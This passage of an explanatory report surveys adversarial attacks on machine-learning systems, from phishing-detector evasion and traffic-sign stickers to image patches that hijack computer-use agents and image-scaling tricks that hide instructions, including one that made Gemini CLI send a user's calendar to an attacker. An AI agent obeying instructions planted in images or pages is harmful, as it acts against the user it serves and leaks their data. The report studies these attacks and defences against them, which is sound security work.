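| Total profit from 100 pictures | €700 | −€1,100 | €3,700 |
| Total profit from 1,000 pictures | €7,000 | €16,000 | €64,000 |

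The hidden change becomes the scammer's better choice only after 250 pictures if people report the scam itself, or after 50 if they report the editing. If the hidden change got past the software only 30% of the time and people reported the scam, it would never become the better choice. The network could also retrain its software before the scammer reaches the break-even point.

Of these numbers, the one-off cost is the most likely to change. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. If a coding agent could build it for €300, the hidden change would overtake the visible one after 25 pictures instead of 250. The evidence about phishers' habits comes from 2021 to 2023, when such tools cost more to build, so it may understate what attackers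 would do now.

Allagan and colleagues estimated the effort needed to evade phishing detectors more systematically, again using scores that they set themselves. They gave one unit to a change that a phisher can make within a day, such as tidying up the links on a page, and four or more to one that takes weeks, such as acquiring an older web address. On a standard set of 11,055 websites, four classifiers caught between 90% and 95% of phishing pages. But half of the pages they caught could get past them with changes totalling two units or less, and over 80% of the lowest-effort evasions relied on the same three features.

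Using a more complex classifier didn't raise the median effort needed to evade it. If a third of phishing pages can evade a classifier with one easy edit, the defender has to make that edit harder or stop relying on the feature it changes. Neither remedy depends on whether people can see the edit.

### When a human reviewer helps

A reviewer can notice that someone has altered the input or that the model's answer is wrong, and an invisible change prevents only the first. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that a specialist may easily catch an attack that adds faint noise to a scan, because the diagnosis won't match what the scan shows. Someone who looks at the cheque or the number plate may likewise easily notice that the model has misread it.

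Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a more difficult attack, which changes the content of the image. They trained networks to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and to remove it from others. The altered images reversed a diagnostic model's answer in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists then viewed a mix of real and altered images and identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. They knew they had to judge whether images were real, so they would probably have caught fewer in ordinary work. Showing them 100 altered images beside the originals didn't reliably help, and two of the five became worse at recognising real images.

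Against that attack, the hospital would do better to check where the image came from. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the scanner store a hash of each image as soon as it is taken. If someone later edits the image, it will no longer match the hash, even if nobody could see the edit. This doesn't help if the attacker has put a patch on the lens, but a technician could find the patch.

Reviewers can also catch only the attacks that are sent to them. The phishing detector's experts got the pages that it was unsure about, so they couldn't correct its confident mistakes. Recipients sometimes catch attacks that software misses. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had got past every layer of security software. Because the study covers only reported messages,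 it can't show how many others people believed.

It also matters when someone notices the change. A bank can reverse a payment after a teller has looked at the cheque, but a stolen password may be in use before anyone reviews the page. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a voice-controlled speaker could simply notify its owner whenever it receives a command. The owner could then notice an attack without hearing anything strange in the original sound.

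### What official guidance and law ask for

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary guidance. It discusses the limits of known defences but doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum level of accuracy for systems.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and some uses of face recognition. It requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording is close to the broad definition of an adversarial example and covers conspicuous patches as well as invisible perturbations. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so developers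 would find it hard to justify testing a system only against small changes if its attackers can make large ones.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these requirements from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

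## Attacks on cameras, speech, text and AI agents

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker sets every value in the file the model receives. Outside the laboratory, a printer, lens, loudspeaker or image-shrinking program often alters the input before it reaches the model, and other people may see or hear it on the way.

| System | What the attacker controls | What alters the input on the way | Who else may notice |
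| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic-sign recognition | Stickers or a printed cover on a sign | Distance, angle, light and the camera | Drivers and passers-by |
| Depth cameras | A pattern on an object | Distance, angle, light and the camera | Anyone near the object |
| Speech recognition | A recording | For an uploaded file, very little; for sound in a room, the loudspeaker, echoes and the microphone | Anyone within earshot |
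| Text filters and translators | The characters of a message | Software that cleans up text, if there is any | Readers and moderators |
| AI assistants | A picture that someone uploads | Compression and resizing | The person who uploads it |
| AI agents that operate a computer | One picture on a web page or desktop | Page layout, resizing and marks that the agent's software adds | The user and other visitors to the page |

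Researchers carried out all the attacks below, some on their own models and some on products already in use. None of the works cited documents a criminal using the attack it describes.

### Printed pictures

Kurakin and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can still work after being printed and photographed. They took mobile phone photographs of printed adversarial images and gave them to an Inception network, which misclassified a large share of them. But printing and photographing undo many small changes. Later researchers usually dealt with this by averaging over many viewing conditions, as in expectation over transformation, or by dropping the limit on the size of the change. Both methods tend to make the change conspicuous.

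Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, argue that small changes are enough for a physical attack if the attacker accounts for the actual printer and camera. At each of 12 steps, they printed the image, photographed it with a phone and measured the loss on the photograph. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a printer, so they chose the next change by assuming that making a pixel brighter in the file also makes it brighter in the photograph. This assumption gets the amounts wrong, but projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which the assumption should usually get right.

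They tried this with six pictures on the classifier ResNet-50. The table shows how many of the six it labelled correctly from photographs of the printouts.

| Budget | Ordinary many-step attack | Attack that uses photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 5 | 5 |
| 2/255 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0 |

The network got one of the unaltered pictures wrong, so the zeros represent five successes in five attempts. An attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed on all five about one time in twenty. The attackers also had the network's gradients and could use the same printer and phone throughout. Fooling the network through a stranger's camera, at another angle and in different light, would be much harder.

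Xu and colleagues call the changes imperceptible because they are small, but didn't test whether viewers notice them. Volunteers in a study mentioned earlier could do no better than guess which photographs of faces had changes of 4/255, so the claim is plausible at that size, but it is less plausible at 16/255.

In a separate experiment, they altered a painting on display in 20 scenes of a driving simulator. Changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel-value range cut a detector's average precision, which falls when it misses objects or reports ones that aren't there, from 43.3% to 4.2%. The number of missed vehicles and pedestrians rose from 306 to 436, and false detections rose from 15 to 110. The simulated scenes are fairly detailed, but they can't show whether such a small change would still fool a detector on a real poster.

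### Stickers on traffic signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A research classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong label to every picture they took in the laboratory and to 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. Human drivers can see the stickers, but they look like ordinary vandalism and people can still read the sign. (An attacker who doesn't care about human drivers could simply remove it.)

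The classifier in that experiment received pictures of the sign alone, but a car's system has to find the sign in a street scene, track it as the car approaches, and decide when to display it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports attacks that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, using changes tailored to speed-limit signs so that people would be less likely to notice them.

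Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, applying three published sticker attacks to four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks were designed to stop the system from detecting the sign at all. The researchers couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two detectors of their own and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They then drove each car past a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, three times for each combination, and checked whether the car displayed the sign.

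Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and practice detector, 28 failed every time. The other two worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had measured transfer mostly between research models.

Those earlier rates didn't even predict which attack would do best. RP2, a version of the method Eykholt's group developed, fooled one of the cars, although it had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, fooled none.

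Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is a kind of memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still registered the sign as they passed the spot. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the system might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

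chance that a real sign stays hidden = pⁿ

chance that a fake sign registers = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, it keeps the real sign hidden throughout only 35% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it keeps the real sign hidden 0.1% of the time, while a fake sign registers at least once 99.9% of the time. These figures treat the moments as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19, so the true gap between hiding a sign and faking one is smaller. When the researchers applied their own measure to earlier attacks, some with apparent success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

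But memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without it also resisted all six attacks the researchers tried on it, and the only car the stickers fooled was one of the three with memory.

The researchers also drove unusually slowly, at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park they used. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the systems had far more chances to detect the sign than on most roads. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But this figure counts every car from the brands they tested, and they tested only one model from each.

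### Patterns that change the apparent distance

Some cars, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place. The distance is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is the number of pixels by which the object shifts from one picture to the other.

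If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.2 metres, a wall that shifts by 20 pixels is 10 metres away. If the wall has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its identical-looking neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 30 pixels and place the wall 6.7 metres away, or measure a shift of 10 pixels and place it 20 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests by a team under Sara Rampazzi, with two universities in Japan. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made an autonomous vehicle's system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The announcement gives no success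 rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

Such a pattern is visible, but it doesn't necessarily arouse suspicion, because fences and many other objects also have regular stripes. Rampazzi points out that these objects could cause the same error without an attacker. Her team therefore changed the depth calculation to handle repeated patterns differently, rather than training the models on more examples of them.

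*DepthVanish* (2025) found that some repeated textures mislead depth software in digital tests but work poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures, which turns them into stripes, made the patches much more effective. The striped patches also misled Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera.

### Sounds that other sounds cover

Loud sounds make quieter ones inaudible if they are close in frequency and occur at nearly the same time. MP3 compression relies on this effect, called masking, to discard sounds that the rest of the music would cover. Engineers can calculate a masking threshold for each moment and frequency in a recording, and a listener won't normally hear an added sound that stays below it.

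Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this threshold to hide changes to recorded speech. The attacker wants the software to transcribe a different sentence from the one that people hear. The search minimises

loss for the chosen sentence + α · average of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the loudness of the change at frequency k, θ(k) is the masking threshold there, and α sets how much audibility counts. Suppose the threshold at one frequency is 55 decibels. A change of 50 decibels then costs nothing. At a frequency where the threshold is only 20 decibels, a change of 30 decibels is much quieter but costs 10. The search first finds a change that produces the chosen sentence, and then reduces whatever rises above the threshold.

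The attack produced the chosen sentence every time, and the researchers concluded from a listening test that people effectively couldn't hear the changes. These results apply to audio files fed directly into the recogniser. A command for a smart speaker would have to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. The researchers also made changes that survived simulated room echoes, which they described as progress towards an attack through the air. A simulated room is an easier test than a real one with an unknown loudspeaker and other noises.

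An attacker would need to mask the hidden television command mentioned earlier only if someone was at home to hear it. Masking does not hide the change from software that examines the frequencies directly, and MP3 compression, which discards masked sounds, may remove some of it.

### Letters that look the same

Computers store text as a series of numbers, which software displays as characters. Different numbers can produce characters that look the same. In Unicode, the standard system, the Latin letter "a" is number 97, and a Cyrillic letter that looks identical in most fonts is number 1072. If someone swaps one for the other, readers still recognise the word, but a language model receives a sequence that may rarely have appeared in its training data.

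Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four tricks of this kind. An attacker can use lookalike letters, insert invisible characters, add codes that change the order in which letters are displayed, or add codes that delete a neighbouring character from the display. The researchers tested these on systems for tasks such as translation and web search. One change considerably worsened the results of vulnerable models, and three made most of the models useless. The attacks needed no access to the models' workings and succeeded against commercial systems from Microsoft and Google as well as open models.

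These attacks come closest in this section to being indistinguishable, because the two texts can look exactly the same on the screen, even to a patient reader who has both. But software can easily find the difference by checking the characters' code numbers, and an English word with a single Cyrillic letter rarely has an innocent explanation. Boucher's group recommends that developers clean up text before it reaches a model. This takes care, because a few languages need invisible characters for correct spelling and many messages legitimately mix alphabets.

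A person who wants to get an insult past a filter can usually just misspell it, since the victim will still understand. Identical-looking letters are more useful when an innocent person has to pass on the text. For example, an attacker might send a contract to a company that will run it through a translation program. (Phishers have long used lookalike letters in web addresses, but those are meant to deceive the person, not a model.)

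### Pictures that commercial assistants misdescribe

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduces M-Attack-V2, which alters a picture so that an AI assistant that accepts images describes the contents of a different one. Like Jia and colleagues' attack, it develops the alteration on freely available image models and relies on it transferring to the assistant.

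An earlier version of the attack adjusted one random crop of the picture at a time to make it resemble the target. The gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles, even when the crops largely overlapped. The practice models divide a picture into a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every square. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at each step, which cancels much of this variation.

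In the main test, with a budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of pictures, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The earlier version succeeded 40%, 40% and 85% of the time. The table shows results from further tests at different budgets.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
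| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The figures from 100 pairs are unstable. GPT-6 Luna has a rate of 58% here but 76% in another of the paper's tables at the same budget, so small differences between models mean little. The effect of the budget is much clearer. At 4/255, the attack seldom works on any of these models except Grok 4.7.

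An attack also counts as successful with a similarity score of only 0.3 out of 1, whereas Jia and colleagues required 0.5. In the main test, the assistant's description matched all the target picture's keywords in only 20% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Ordinary processing doesn't reliably remove the change. In tests on older models, after JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded on 97% of pictures with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini 2.5 and 68% with Claude 3.7. Partly redrawing the picture with a diffusion model, a much stronger treatment, cut the success rate to between 6% and 8%. Letting the model reason about the picture helped little. OpenAI's o3 sometimes flagged a suspicious area and examined it more closely, but its final answer still matched the attacker's target.

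The detection rates of 42% and 27.4% come from the researchers' own test, in which participants labelled each of 50 pictures, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean".

| Budget | Altered pictures identified | Unaltered pictures flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |

Participants hardly ever flagged an unaltered picture, which suggests that they were cautious rather than unable to see the larger changes. The 42% therefore probably makes those changes seem better hidden than they were. The sensitivity calculated from the two percentages is higher than the 1.2 to 1.5 that students achieved with single images in *Hide and Seek*. At 8/255, people were much worse at telling the pictures apart, and the attack still worked about half the time on the GPT-6 models.

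A second test compared four attacks at 16/255. The researchers told ten people that half of 40 pictures were altered and asked them to choose the 20 most altered. All 40 were actually altered, ten by each attack. People chose 32% of M-Attack-V2's pictures and 84% of those from the most conspicuous attack. The four percentages had to average 50% because each person chose half the pictures, so they show which attacks were more noticeable but not how often anyone would notice them.

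### Pictures that act as commands

A wrong description can lead to a wrong action if the model operates a computer. A computer-use agent takes a screenshot and gives it to a model along with the user's request. The model's reply includes the next action, such as a mouse click or a line of code, which other software carries out. The agent then repeats the process with a new screenshot. Because the model processes the user's request and everything on the screen together, a picture that steers its reply can determine what the computer does next.

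The user can see the same screen as the agent, so if an attacker writes an instruction in a pop-up window, the user can read it and stop the agent. A text filter may also catch it. If the instruction is visible in a social media post, someone may report the post before many agents have opened the page. Hiding the instruction in a small perturbation avoids these risks. Secrecy matters less when an agent works unattended. Even when the instruction is hidden, a watchful user may still notice what the agent does.

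In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues tested such "malicious image patches" in a simulated Windows environment. The agent used Llama 3.2, an open model whose gradients the researchers could calculate. They placed a patch in a desktop background or a social media post, where it took up about a seventh of the screen. The patch had to make the model write one of two exact programs, one that overloaded the computer's memory or one that opened a pornographic website.

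A patch designed for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that combination, but never on a different screenshot. The researchers then designed patches using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. The table shows how often these patches worked, with ranges that cover both locations and both programs. Random choice is a setting that makes the model's replies more varied.

| What the agent encountered | Success without random choice | Success with random choice |
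| --- | --- | --- |
| The requests and screens used in the design | 100% | 90–93% |
| New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| New requests and screens, and different software for marking buttons and text | 40–98% | 24–71% |

The patches also worked when the agent came across them in the middle of a task, though less reliably. Without random choice, the success rate on new screens was 67% for the memory program and 42% for the website.

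The attack depends much more on the model. A patch designed for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked on all three but failed on a fourth from the same family. The experiments also assumed that no desktop icon covered the patch and that the malicious post came first in the feed. Aichberger and colleagues reply that an attack that rarely succeeds could still do harm. If hundreds of millions of people used agents, an attack that worked on one in a million would affect hundreds of computers.

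Their experiments measured whether the model wrote the attacker's program. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed the attack through to its effects on the computer. They placed patches on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that led to those pages. The attackers' 15 goals included copying a private security key, deleting a folder and stopping a network service. They tested each of five open models on 120 cases, using two pages and four tasks for each goal.

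| Model | Wrote the attacker's text | Agent's software recognised the action | Attack had its intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

No attack on UI-TARS succeeded, although a test based only on the model's text would have ranked it as the most vulnerable. UI-TARS often clicked in the wrong place or drifted away from the task. More than half of the 122 successful attacks were on Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers measured the text in offline tests and the other two outcomes on live pages, so part of the drop between the first two columns may come from how the browser displays and compresses the picture.

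In a separate check, a patch produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was designed for, but in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. An attacker would therefore need to know where the patch will appear on the victim's screen, which can change with the window size or a new banner at the top of the page.

The budget in these experiments was about 32 brightness steps, so people could probably see something was wrong with the picture. The agent's action might be harder to spot. In one case, the agent opened a terminal (a window for typed commands), ran the attacker's command and went back to its original job. All the harmless tasks in the main experiment also required a terminal, so a user wouldn't find an open one strange. This choice of tasks may also have made the attack easier, because the agent was already going to type a command.

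Both experiments used open models whose gradients the attackers could calculate. M-Attack-V2 works on commercial models without access to their gradients, but it only makes them misdescribe a picture, which takes far less precision than making them write an exact command. None of the three studies shows a hidden perturbation taking control of a commercial agent.

### Instructions that appear when a picture shrinks

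Attackers have a simpler way to give commercial systems instructions that the user can't see. Many systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, so the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees. An attacker can arrange the pixels so that text becomes readable only in the smaller version.

According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), this is possible because shrinking algorithms don't treat all pixels equally. Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each block of 16 pixels becomes one. The crudest method keeps one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. The kept pixels make up only about 6% of the original, but they determine everything the model receives. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a source picture S that satisfies

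‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

where T is the picture that the attacker wants the model to receive. Here ε limits the difference between T and the shrunken picture, instead of the difference between the original and the altered one. A method that gives all 16 pixels equal weight makes the attack much harder, because the attacker then has to change the average brightness of each block, which the user is more likely to see.

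*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports successful attacks on several products, including Google's Gemini website, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. Its most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that people operate by typing commands. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and text hidden in it made the system send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address.

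The theft also depended on a setting that let the system use connected services without asking the user. The program showed no preview of the smaller picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large version instead, so checking it would not have helped.

In these attacks, the model reads the text in the picture correctly but mistakenly treats it as an order from the user. The text really is in the picture the model receives, so a model that withstood every small perturbation would still read it. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) points out that researchers still test most image attacks on assistants and agents at a single image size, which would miss instructions that appear only at another.

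Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. It considers it more important to require the user's approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

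## Training networks to withstand attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself, unlike detectors, which only look for signs of an attack. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. Stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of networks trained this way but haven't broken the method, whereas most rival defenses have been broken.

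### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss low on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is ordinary training. If the result were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those images, whatever method the attacker used. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry's group used projected gradient descent as a stand-in. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, the training loop is:

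1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Take seven gradient steps of size 2 that raise the loss, clipping the image back into the budget whenever it leaves.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
6. Go on to the next batch, and attack every image afresh when it comes round again.

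It isn't obvious that the fifth step works, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, lets a developer ignore this for smooth functions and use the gradient at the current worst case. Neural networks aren't quite smooth, and seven steps find only an approximate worst case, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In the experiments, though, the loss under attack fell steadily.

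Adversarial training takes extra computation because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Most later work on CIFAR-10 uses ten steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a ten-step training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

Training against an attack that takes a single large step would take much less computation, but Mądry's group found that it fails when the allowed changes are large. The network learns to recognise the narrow set of changes that the single step produces, and has no resistance to an attack with many steps. The network also has to be larger than usual, because keeping a whole box of altered versions of every image on the correct side requires a more complex boundary than separating the images alone. When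 the researchers trained very small networks against the many-step attack, the networks gave every image the same label.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most other defences of the time needed less computation and seemed to work better. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none gave a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, a fault known as gradient masking. The three researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the designers' limits on how much the input could be changed.

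Rounding is the simplest example. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network sees it. A value of 115 becomes 128, and so do 114 and 116, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the pixel. But the weakness is still there. If the attacker lowers 115 by four steps to 111, the defence rounds it to 96, which turns a change of 4 into a change of 32.

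Athalye and colleagues got round this by using the real defence when calculating the network's answer and a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the network, g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can pretend that g does nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The researchers called the method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, the same technique used to design the 3D-printed turtle.

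| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar treatments | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
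| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% | 47% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their budgets and sets of images differ. The first row is the most telling, because adversarial training does better without the recoding than with it. The recoded network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

The designers could have noticed. Changes borrowed from another network had cut the recoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker who can see inside the model should never do worse than one who can't, so a result like that means that the direct attack is failing for some technical reason. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs: one step works better than many, random guessing finds errors that the gradient misses, a larger budget doesn't help, or an unlimited budget still leaves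 some answers correct. (With an unlimited budget the attacker can replace the picture altogether, so accuracy has to reach zero.)

Researchers soon began to present a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs on the list. Athalye's group had warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it doesn't. Defences that inject random noise into the network can pass the checks even when their apparent robustness comes from a masked gradient.

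### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues compare it to the final test on unseen data in ordinary machine learning, because the test has to start again if the designer changes the defence afterwards. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but a defence that survives many attacks is still unproven.

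By 2020 most designers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences that had been tested this way and got past all of them. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each has to fit the particular defence.

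This makes it hard to compare hundreds of models, so *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth is the Square Attack, which uses no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. If one attack fools a network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

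In ordinary projected gradient descent, the tester must choose a step size, and a poor choice makes the network look robust. AutoAttack's version starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

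It also uses a loss that a network can't defeat by inflating its scores, which is how defensive distillation had fooled earlier attacks. For a correctly classified image, this loss is

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, this loss equals −2/4, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies all its scores by 100, its answers stay the same and the loss is still −0.5 (−200/400). The gradient of the usual loss would vanish.

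Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10 percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. Evidence is mixed on how closely it measures a model's true robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derived an attack in a different way and got almost identical results on the leading models, but Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

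The public leaderboard RobustBench lists more than 120 models and tests them with AutoAttack. It also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. To make its fixed test more trustworthy, RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run their own optimisation before producing an output, because these most often interfere with gradient attacks.

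### Cleaning the image first

Those rules exclude the most popular recent alternative to adversarial training, cleaning the image before classifying it. The developer adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. Because the diffusion model is trained to produce natural pictures, the result should look natural and no longer contain the perturbation. The classifier needs no special training. PixelDefend was an early, related method.

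Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025) that the reasoning is flawed. The diffusion model is also a neural network, and an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole process can make it produce a picture that the classifier gets wrong.

Earlier tests had missed this for two reasons. First, the cleaning takes so many steps that storing everything needed for the gradient would exhaust a computer's memory, so researchers recalculated parts of it. Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in all the existing programs for doing this. In some, for example, rounding made the recalculated steps happen at slightly different times from the original ones. Second, the cleaning is random, and most researchers had cleaned each attacked image only once. If an image fools the system 10% of the time, a single test will usually miss it, but an attacker who can submit it ten times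 has a 65% chance of success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The table shows the accuracy of two purification systems, DiffPure and GDMP, on CIFAR-10. On unaltered images, both score around 90%. The first four rows use the standard budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Counts as a success if it fools | DiffPure | GDMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffHammer, an earlier attack, with its original gradients | one of ten cleaned copies | 22.7% | 27.5% |
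| DiffHammer with corrected gradients | one of ten | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | one of ten | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | most of ten | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Smooth changes across neighbouring pixels | most of 128 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Kassis and colleagues suggest cleaning several copies of an image and taking a majority vote. This helps a good deal against ordinary attacks, but not against the attack that replaces the norm limit with a requirement that the LPIPS distance stay below 0.05. They take that threshold from earlier work as proof that people won't notice the change, and didn't test it on viewers. They used only 256 images, so 0.4% is a single image, but sampling error can't plausibly account for the defence's failure.

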